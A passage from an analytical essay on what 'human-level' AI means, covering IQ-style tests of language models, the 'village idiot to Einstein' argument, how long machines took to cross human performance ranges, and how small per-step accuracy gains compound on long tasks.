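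The choice of tests also matters. In their 2024 study, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that verbal comprehension and working memory scores rose together, but this pattern did not hold when they included perceptual reasoning. This evidence is also weak, because only six models took the perceptual tests and most scored near the bottom of the scale. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* offers a less flattering explanation for the large factor it found, which is that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

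Even a solid general factor among models wouldn't make human-level claims easier to establish. A buyer could guess from it that a model that beats its rivals at mathematics also beats them at programming, but not how either skill compares with a person's. Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If all of them score zero on long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did under the ten-domain definition, the scores don't vary, so that test can't correlate with any other and has no effect on the factor.

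### Tests made for machines

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr et al., 2025) concludes that researchers should replace human tests with new ones developed for AI. It argues that human tests are calibrated to a particular population, and that using them on a language model without checking that they still work is a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured. It adds that models may have seen the questions before, and that trivial changes to a prompt can change the score.

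This argument is strong against inferring a trait from a score, such as "GPT-5.6 is more intelligent than 99 percent of people", but weaker against a direct comparison of performance. If GPT-5.6 solves more unpublished puzzles than a group of adults given the same set, it is better at those puzzles, and we don't need a theory of intelligence to establish that. A definition of human-level AI could use only such comparisons, provided that it tests every ability that matters and never treats one ability as evidence of another.

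Tests made for machines can be easy for them even when difficulty is defined mathematically. Hernández-Orallo helped design one in the 1990s that used sequences whose difficulty he calculated from the length of the shortest program that could generate them. The student's 2003 program scored slightly better than humans on it.

A more recent example is the AIQ Benchmark, which Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. It has 428 questions in nine subtests modelled on the Wechsler scale, but its digit strings are up to 1,600 digits long instead of nine. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the oldest model they tested on it, scored between 39 and 67 percent on the four memory subtests. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 100 percent on all four, so within a few generations, subtests designed to go far beyond human limits could no longer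 measure improvement. Progress in vision was slower. Scores for spotting what is missing from a picture rose from 53 percent to 80 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the study.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90 percent on algebra puzzles in words and 69 percent on those in pictures. Partly because of such gaps, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that a flaw in the models' architecture limits their vision. Their own results make this doubtful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97 percent in both formats. They also standardised the benchmark against Gemini 1.5 Flash instead of people, so it can track progress between models but can't show whether any model has reached human level.

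Some tests for machines check abilities that people taking a human test are assumed to have. Google DeepMind released one such test, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. It checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly reworded, as Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*. A psychologist would rarely check for this consistency in someone with an IQ of 136.

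### Whether human scores contain real thresholds

An IQ of 130 would be a natural threshold for machines if something changed in people at about that score. The best-known such claim is that creativity rises with IQ up to about 120 and then stops rising. Researchers used to test this by splitting people into two groups at 120 and comparing the correlation between IQ and creativity in each, which assumes the threshold's location in advance. Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, instead fitted two joined straight lines to data from 297 people and estimated where the lines met.

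The IQ at which the bend appeared depended on how creativity was measured. It was about 85 for the number of ideas people produced, about 100 when two original ideas were enough, and about 120 when the standard was many original ideas. There was no bend for actual creative achievements. An easy standard probably leaves able people little room to do better, so the test itself may create at least part of the threshold. In *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) used three methods to look for a bend in two samples of 456 and 438 people and found none. They recommended abandoning the threshold hypothesis.

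Other achievements don't level off at 120 either. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used data from four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Higher scores in youth were associated with better education, jobs and health later, and the relationship was mostly linear. Allowing for a curve explained on average only another 0.1 percent of the variation, and they found no score above which more ability stopped helping. The evidence is strong at 120, since a sample of that size should include more than 4,000 people above that score. It is much weaker at 145, since only about 65 people should score higher, and it can't show what happens beyond the human range.

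Most of the familiar cutoffs on the IQ scale were set for administrative reasons. Mensa admits the top 2 percent because it needs an entry rule, and a person just below the cutoff hardly differs from one just above. This does little harm in club admissions, but Florida once used a similar cutoff to decide whether it could execute a man.

In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability. Florida's courts required a measured IQ of 70 or below before they would consider other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, whom Florida had sentenced to death for a 1978 murder, scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Florida's rule was unconstitutional because it ignored measurement error. The majority explained that a measured 71 generally indicates a true score between 66 and 76 with 95 percent confidence.

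That margin of five points corresponds to a standard error of about 2.5. If errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the person, someone who scores 71 has about a one-in-three chance of having a true score of 70 or lower. Someone whose true score was 68 would get 71 or more about one time in six. The Court required states to let a defendant within the margin present other evidence, such as how he had coped with daily life. Moving the line to 75 would have created the same problem for people who scored 76. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that several tests would narrow the error. He was right about the statistics, since four tests with independent errors would halve the margin, but Hall's scores over 40 years had ranged from 60 to 80.

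A threshold for machines also needs a margin of error, which could be wider than Hall's. Suppose a contract takes effect when a model reaches an IQ of 130 on a test of 35 puzzles, and the model has an 80 percent chance of solving each one. Across equally hard sets of puzzles, the number it solves would have a standard deviation of √(35 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.4. At 2.6 IQ points per puzzle, that is about six points, so the 95 percent margin is about 12. If the model scored anywhere from 118 to 142, it would be uncertain whether it had reached 130.

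Alito's remedy of repeated testing works better for machines than for people, because a model doesn't get tired or remember the last test. Averaging its scores on sixteen fresh sets of puzzles would cut the margin of error from 12 points to three. But repetition removes only random error. If GPT-5.4 Pro took the public test a hundred times in words and a hundred times in images, its scores might stay near 73 in one format and 145 in the other. The average would be about 109, which wouldn't describe its performance in either format, so someone would still have to decide which one counts.

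A machine's IQ score also differs from a person's in what can be inferred from it. Florida's cutoff was crude, but IQ was relevant to the law because people with very low scores usually struggle with money, work and other parts of daily life. The Court could also check Hall's score against how he had lived. Nobody has established which other abilities come with a score of 130 in a machine, so a contract or safety rule that depends on those abilities would have to require direct tests of them.

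## What the similarity of human brains shows about machines

People also use the range of human intelligence to predict how fast machines will improve. If everyone from a severely impaired person to Einstein falls within a narrow band of possible minds, a machine that reaches the bottom of the band should soon pass the top. It would then hardly matter whether "human-level" meant a typical adult or a leading expert, because a machine would pass both at nearly the same time.

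### From the "village idiot" to Einstein

The argument has five steps:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. Human ability nevertheless runs from severe impairment to Einstein's.
3. Small changes in design are therefore enough to span the human range.
4. Engineers can make small changes quickly.
5. AI will therefore cross the human range quickly, and "human-level" will describe a brief moment.

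Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) presents the best-known image of this similarity. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, complained that people picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. His line places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and extends far to the right. He thought the two humans differ by no more than "engine tweaks", because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

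When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, but the two men may have been thinking of different kinds of distance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* separates how well a mind performs from how much work it takes to build one. Neither has to match how similar two brains look, so Einstein's brain could closely resemble the idiot's even though Einstein was far better at physics.

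Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about the first three steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a talk excerpted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he added a timetable in which AI reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more still. He then has it passing Ed Witten, a leading physicist, a few moments later.

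The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Even if two finished brains differ only slightly, an engineer who has built neither can't infer from this how much work separates one from the other.

### The broken rocket car

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) uses an analogy to explain the problem. A motor enthusiast has a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, but some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. She is building her own car, which is still slower than all of them. Because the cars in the yard are so alike, she expects that once hers reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be very fast.

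A slow rocket car may be a fast one with a broken fuel tank. It already contains almost all the design work that a fast car needs, and a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon. Engineers took about two centuries to get from the first car that could do more than two miles an hour to a rocket car. Similarly, the cleverest people may have better copies of the common human design, while a severely impaired person has a damaged copy. An AI that performs like the impaired person is not a damaged copy of that design, so a small repair would not make it perform like the cleverest people.

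Grace's second, more extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed dead people years ago but did not quickly go on to surpass living people. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed that this difference was important but said it supported her point, since brains with similar structures can differ in ways that can't be seen from structure alone.

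The same reader also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a design they already had. Grace thought this unlikely, because the leading AI system is by definition the best that anyone has managed to build, and it would be strange to have a good design only in broken, easily fixed copies. That was reasonable in 2015, but it looks less safe now. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in ARC Prize's official harness, was much like one of those broken copies, since changing two settings nearly tripled its score. Fixing a fault of this kind can move a machine across part of the human range in an afternoon. We have to study a particular system to learn whether it has such a fault, because we can't tell from the anatomy of human brains.

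### Why harmful mutations produce a range

Grace also argued that people would probably differ a good deal in intelligence no matter how hard it was to improve the human brain. Her reason is mutation–selection balance. Every generation adds new mutations, some of which do harm. People who carry the harmful ones leave slightly fewer descendants on average, so natural selection removes these mutations, but slowly.

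Suppose each person is born with U new harmful mutations that affect the brain, and selection removes a fraction s of all such mutations in each generation. If people carry n of them on average, the population gains U per person and loses s × n. The two are equal when

n = U / s.

Suppose U is 1 and s is 1 percent (both numbers are invented). People then carry 100 harmful mutations on average, and the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100). If each mutation lowers IQ by 1.5 points and the losses add up, this variation alone gives IQ a standard deviation of 15 points, which equals the standard deviation of IQ across the whole population. Somebody with 80 of the mutations would have an IQ of 130, and somebody with 120 would have an IQ of 70.

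The standard deviation in this calculation would be 15 points whether an engineer needed a week or a thousand years to design a better brain. It does depend on how much harm each mutation does. If each one lowered intelligence by a tenth of a point and selection against it were just as strong, the standard deviation would be only one point. So AI Impacts claims only that people must differ noticeably in intelligence if new mutations affect it significantly.

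This explanation weakens the original argument even if it hasn't been proved. Suppose someone thinks brains are equally likely to be easy or hard to improve. If they are easy to improve, she sees a 95 percent chance of a wide human range. If they are hard to improve, she still sees an 80 percent chance, because of mutations. Observing a wide range should then raise her probability that brains are easy to improve from 50 to only about 54 percent.

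Machines also differ from people in how they are copied. Children inherit their parents' genes with new mutations, but a company can copy a trained model's weights exactly. The copies therefore lack the variation between idiots and Einsteins that the argument starts from.

### What the genetics would have to show

Grace's reply holds only if harmful mutations account for much of the variation in human intelligence and the harm a mutation does reveals little about how hard it is to improve the design. She acknowledged the second condition. If intelligence depended mainly on one factor, such as the number of neurons, engineers could learn what to increase from a mutation that reduced it.

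The first condition clearly holds at the bottom of the range, where damage to a single gene can cause severe intellectual disability, much as a broken fuel tank disables a car. Within the ordinary range the picture is less clear, because intelligence depends on thousands of common genetic variants that each have a tiny effect. A variant that a third of the population carries may not be damage. It may, for instance, help with something else while slightly lowering test scores.

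Rare variants fit Grace's account better, since selection tends to stop harmful mutations from becoming common. In *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence and personality*, Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018) studied about 20,000 people in Scottish families. They estimated that variants which standard genetic tests capture poorly, many of them rare, explain over half of the genetic variation in intelligence. Rarity isn't proof of harm, though, and their result doesn't show whether the people at the very top have unusually few harmful mutations or an unusual set of helpful ones. Some of the human range also comes from non-genetic differences, such as schooling, that involve neither a worse design nor a damaged copy of a good one.

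So the reply is stronger for the gap between severe impairment and ordinary ability than for the gap between ordinary ability and Einstein's. Step 4 still lacks support, because uncertainty about the genetics isn't evidence that the second gap is easy to engineer. AI Impacts lists discoveries that would be evidence. One would be that human intelligence is rising rapidly because of new architectural features in the brain, since such features would presumably be easy to find.

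Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) raises a different objection. Even if mutations account for the differences between people, they don't explain why the gap between a mouse and an average person seems immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. In the post, Scott Alexander considers several explanations, including that the range of human intelligence really is enormous. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would be gaining four points a year, and at that rate would need 37.5 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

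Alexander found this shocking but could not rule it out. He also worried that if evolution produced such a huge gap between apes and people in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as engineers can make a hydrogen bomb bigger by adding hydrogen.

### How far brain size goes

Brain size offers a way to put numbers on these distances. One standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 percent. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and a mouse has about 75 million neurons to a human's 85 billion, or roughly one for every 1,130. If each standard deviation multiplies size by 1.1, then a brain that is R times smaller lies

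log R / log 1.1

standard deviations below the human average. If each standard deviation is instead a fixed amount, one-tenth of an average human brain, the distances come out quite differently:

| Animal | Size relative to a human | Distance in factors of 1.1 | Distance in fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1/3 | about 12 | about 7 |
| Mouse | 1/1,130 | about 74 | about 10 |

The first method puts the mouse six times as far away as the chimpanzee. This fits Yudkowsky's picture, since hardly anyone is more than six standard deviations from the human average. The second puts the mouse only a little beyond the chimpanzee. Both methods use the same brains and nearly agree within the human range, so we can't tell from measurements of people which one to use for mice.

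The link between brain size and intelligence in people is also weak. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants, found that most reasonable estimates of the correlation with IQ were in the mid-0.20s. At 0.25, brain size accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. A person whose brain was 12 standard deviations smaller than average would have an expected IQ three standard deviations below average, or 55. The same calculation gives a mouse an IQ of about minus 180. People with an IQ of 55 can usually hold a conversation, and no chimpanzee can, so either chimpanzee brains differ from ours in more than size or size matters more outside the human range than within it.

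tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, tried to convert the human range into computing power ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). This blogger on the forum LessWrong asked how much neuron counts would have to vary if they alone explained all differences in intelligence. If they now explain 5 percent of the variation, their standard deviation would have to be √(1/0.05), or 4.47, times as large. Starting from a high estimate of 17 percent, that gives 76 percent. The cleverest of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above the middle, and so would have 1 + 6.5 × 0.76, or about six times, the typical "effective neuron count". For the kind of network behind present language models, tickybob reckons that six times the size calls for about 36 times the computing, a little less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

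This is explicitly a toy model, and it breaks down at the lower end. Anybody more than 1.3 standard deviations below average, about one person in eleven, would have a negative number of effective neurons. One commenter suggested that the causes of intelligence might multiply instead of adding. If each standard deviation multiplied the effective count by 1.76, nobody would fall below zero, but the genius would have about 40 times the typical count, and the same rule would then require about 1,600 times the computing. The estimated gap between ordinary people and geniuses therefore depends heavily on whether the causes add or multiply. IQ scores can't be used to test this, because testers fit them to a bell curve however the underlying quantity is distributed.

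### Small differences near the top

A 2024 LessWrong post, *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, applies a version of step 3 only to the top of the range. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein explained Brownian motion, proposed that light comes in quanta and introduced special relativity. He achieved far more than other leading physicists, but the post argues that he was only a bit better than they were at seeing deep connections, and that his brain certainly didn't need three times as much training. Small changes in a brain's settings may therefore produce large changes in what it can accomplish around Einstein's level. The post warns that an AI nearing that level could leap ahead even without redesigning itself.

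Several commenters offered other explanations. One pointed out that evolution had little reason to make people good at abstract physics, so a lucky combination of genes may have been able to produce easy improvements. AI developers already tune their systems for mathematics and science, and have probably made many of the easy improvements. On this account, a machine at Einstein's level would not then improve suddenly. Another commenter credited Einstein's creativity and his willingness to question established theories more than his raw brainpower.

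A further objection is that scientific credit goes to whoever is first, which can exaggerate small differences in ability. Suppose two physicists work through the same five problems, and each problem takes one of them 100 weeks and the other 95. If both move on as soon as either has published, the faster one makes all five discoveries and the slower one makes none, though their speeds differ by only about 5 percent. Einstein's record may partly reflect a small lead of this kind, in which case it is weak evidence about how steeply intelligence rises near the top.

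The post's advice to watch for unusually rapid improvement during training and stop to investigate it makes sense under either account. A small lead over every human scientist could matter a great deal even if the machine's underlying ability grew smoothly.

### How long machines have taken

Step 5 is a prediction, and machines have already crossed the human range at several tasks. AI Impacts estimated how long each crossing took, counting from the first system at a beginner's level to the first one at or above the top human level:

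| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | superhuman, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | superhuman, 2017 | over 30 |
| Draughts | beginner, about 1956 | level with the champion, 1994 | about 38, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | high professional, 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet (naming pictures) | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

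The endpoints vary a good deal in quality. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the gap between two players, so that a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. The starting point is a program from 1957 with a rating of about 800, a figure from a book that gives no source. The endpoint is 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902 and the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts didn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov because winning one match doesn't make a machine the stronger player overall. The comparison between Rybka and Kasparov is also unreliable, since Elo ratings from separate groups of players don't share a common scale.

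In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relied on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. She chose 2017 as the year they surpassed the best human because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May, and a new version in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. She reasoned that if the May version would have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke, the October version would have won most of them.

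The draughts dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* are even less certain. The evidence for the lower end includes a rise in IBM's share price after the company showed a program to its shareholders. The upper end is the 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, the Chinook team's own record, attributes the 1994 title to "human frailty". It also lists a 1996 tournament in which Chinook finished far ahead of the strongest players in the United States, so a stricter endpoint would add only about two years.

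Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the lower end of the human range on private conversations with people who write programs to play the game. At the upper end, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018. His dates for the two ends are 20 years apart, though he gives the time between them as about 21. The early programs played the original StarCraft, but AlphaStar played its sequel. AlphaStar had reached only a high professional level, and whether it reached even that depends on how quickly the rules let a machine issue commands.

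ImageNet, in which a player has five guesses to name what is in a photograph, is the exception. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried it and got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81. AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with 84.7 percent. The top of the human range was 94.9 percent, set by the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures, and a Microsoft system passed it in 2015. Machines crossed this range much faster than the one in chess because the "untrained" people had been recognising objects all their lives. Machines had taken more than 14 years to reach that untrained level.

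Machines can take years to cross even a short range of human performance, however. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, systems that look for this eye disease in photographs started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. For many other tasks, nobody can work out a crossing time because researchers have compared machines only with experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes.

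These records count strongly against the idea that machines always pass quickly through the human range. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because people get better at games with practice. A reader of *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) suggested that a grandmaster may differ from a beginner mostly in training, so the human range in chess could be wide even if people's general abilities were nearly equal. Calendar time also doesn't show how fast a single system can improve. In 2017, AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours of playing against itself, although researchers had taken sixty years to develop a system that could do that.

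Grace suggested that progress in chess may have been slow because the algorithms made poor use of extra hardware. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time their computing power doubled. She estimated very roughly, from the correlation between brain size and intelligence, that a human player would gain about 300 points if their brain doubled in size. Climbing from 800 to 2902, about 2,100 points, would take 35 to 70 doublings at the programs' rate and seven at the brain's. If computing power doubled every two years, a program that scaled like her hypothetical brain would cross the range in 14 years, even without better algorithms.

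### Language models and the human range

Language models have crossed parts of the range faster than that. On the bar exam, OpenAI went from GPT-3.5, which beat hardly any first-time candidates, to GPT-4, which beat most of them, in no more than about a year. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* covers a wider set of technical and scientific tests. It puts models and groups of people on one scale, according to which tests they pass and how hard models find those tests:

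| Human group | Score | When leading models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

By this account, models went from average to expert in about three years and will take about five to go from average to top performer. The strongest model in the data is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the date for reaching top performer is an extrapolation, and newer models may already have made it out of date. The scale gives little support to the idea that Einstein and the village idiot are close together in intelligence, since an expert is as far from a top performer as an average person is from an expert. But the scale is based on how difficult tasks are for AI, and the distances between human brains may be quite different.

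The human scores behind the table are a weak basis for comparison. On the MATH mathematics benchmark, one doctoral student in computer science set the lower score of 40 percent, and one winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad set the upper score of 90 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers each, "skilled generalists" from other fields scored 21.9 percent. That is below the 25 percent a model would average by guessing, because the test's makers had picked questions that such people got wrong.

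The Policy Lab also left out eight of its 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense that people find easy and models have found hard. With those included, average humans ranked above domain experts. That makes no sense as a ranking of people, but it is a fair sign of how unevenly the models' abilities had developed.

Even allowing for all this, language models have taken a few years, not decades, to go from ordinary to expert scores on exam-style questions, as machines did on ImageNet. That is much faster than in chess but far slower than Bostrom's few moments, and it has given companies time to sell several generations of models that score between an average person and an expert. Machines also enter and leave this range at different times for different skills. In chess they entered it in about 1957 and left it in 2006, and in many kinds of physical work they have yet to get through it.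 Counting all skills together, machines have spent nearly seventy years somewhere inside the range that J. Storrs Hall called "diahuman".

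## How a small improvement becomes a large jump in a score

When a task has many steps and one mistake spoils the result, a slight gain in accuracy at each step can turn frequent failure into frequent success. This may partly explain why language models passed human scores so quickly.

### One mistake in a hundred steps

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, and its success at one step has no effect on the others. It then completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

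n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Success on 5 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 98% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 percent halves the number of mistakes, which doubles the length of task a system can complete. For a weak system, the same half-point gain, from 80 to 80.5 percent, only raises the length from 3.1 steps to 3.2.

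Suppose people complete the 100-step task half the time, which by the same formula means they get about 99.3 percent of steps right. A system at 99 percent then scores well below people and one at 99.5 percent scores well above them, although both are within about a third of a percentage point of people's accuracy per step. The size of the jump also depends on the length of the test. On five steps the same improvement makes little difference, and on 1,000 steps both systems nearly always fail.

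*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress can seem to slow down on short tests while the length of task that models can complete keeps growing exponentially. One of its experiments measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the steps were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99 and 99.95 percent per step.

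### When one mistake leads to another

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then called out one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a correct record in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

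The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as more of the earlier answers were wrong. Larger models lost less accuracy to length, but not to earlier mistakes. Models that reason before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

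*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell more sharply than it would if mistakes were independent. The study gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models repetitive jobs to do without tools, such as moving every letter in a string one place along the alphabet. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high as the jobs got longer and then collapsed, at lengths from 7 to 344 items. A drop this steep makes jumps in scores larger, because a system can go from failing a test to passing it when its point of collapse moves from just below the test's length to just above it.

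A constant success rate per step can seem to fit even when the data contradict it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models and found that pⁿ described the decline in success better than two other curves in 28 of 36 cases. Yet in the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of the run to 44 percent in the last third.

Accuracy can also differ between kinds of step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a small model a bookkeeping task of 400 steps. The model kept a running count without error in 8,000 steps, but its error rate at spotting repeated records rose from about 0.2 percent per step to 1.1 percent after step 200, partly because the late repeats included records it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier. When Serval planted a count that was ten too high, the model kept counting from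 it in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs, Serval repeated the true count before each message, and the model returned to it within two steps.

If most of the risk lies in a few difficult steps, the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that this is true of language models, whose errors cluster at a small number of key points in a text. Suppose a 100-step task has five hard steps, each with a 10 percent chance of failure, and the rest are safe. The system succeeds 59 percent of the time, about the same as if every step had a 0.5 percent chance of failure. If a 200-step task has only six hard steps, the system still succeeds 53 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if every step had a 0.5 percent chance of failure.

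Correcting mistakes changes the result far more. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, 20 disks require 1,048,575 moves. A system with 99 percent accuracy should make its first mistake after about 100 of them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had models answer each move repeatedly until one answer led every other by k votes, and threw out replies that looked unreliable. If there is only one rival answer and the attempts are independent, the right answer wins with probability

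1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If a model is 99 percent accurate on each step, requiring an answer to lead by three votes gives a 34 percent chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99 percent chance. The system completed a task of this length with no errors, using fairly small models. Most real work is harder to divide into steps that a program can put to a vote.

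Long chains of steps remain difficult for recent systems. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write programs that simulate 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, although its score fell less when it ran inside OpenAI's coding software.

### Ord's half-life

Real tasks rarely come in equal steps, so Toby Ord used METR's measure of length instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

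2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The half-life model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99 percent of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long. METR measured a larger drop in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with 80 percent lengths four to six times shorter than the 50 percent lengths.

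In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because a more flexible curve, the Weibull, fitted METR's data better. The Weibull gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale and k the shape. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

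These values affect what "human-level" means for long tasks. Suppose an agent and a person both succeed half the time at one-hour tasks. At eight-hour tasks, the person would succeed 22 percent of the time and the agent 9 percent, but at tasks of seven and a half minutes, the agent would succeed 82 percent of the time and the person 73 percent. The comparison may overstate how well people do at long tasks, because the human curve mixes workers of different ability, and the ones who succeed at long tasks are probably the best.

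The choice of curve matters even more when the required reliability is high. An agent with a 50 percent length of ten hours has a 99 percent length of about nine minutes if its failure rate is constant, but only about 30 seconds if k is 0.6. A third curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord reports that it gives a 99 percent length 20 times as long as the Weibull does. A rule that took effect when an agent reached 99 percent reliability on one-hour tasks would need direct tests at that length, because extrapolation could get the date wrong by years.

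Ord's revised view may itself be a product of averaging. Suppose an agent completes 90 percent of easy one-hour tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, with a constant failure rate in each group. If there are equal numbers of each, it completes 60 percent of all one-hour tasks. At two hours, it completes 81 percent of the easy tasks and 9 percent of the hard ones, an average of 45 percent. A constant failure rate across the whole set would give 36 percent. The overall failure rate seems to fall only because easy tasks make up a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

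Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind can't rule out a rising failure rate, and proposed using repeated runs instead. In the example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 45 percent of the time (the average of 81 and 9), the same rate as one run of a two-hour task. If failure became less likely as each task went on, the chance that both short runs succeed would be lower than the chance that the long one does. Zhao did not clearly find this pattern for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising failure rate. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured instead of estimated.

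Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and coding. Its conclusions also rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Still, its point about averaging is sound, and it removes the main evidence that failure rates fall within a task. Controlled experiments mostly suggest that the rates rise, at least for systems that don't reason at length or check their work.

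### The dispute over emergent abilities

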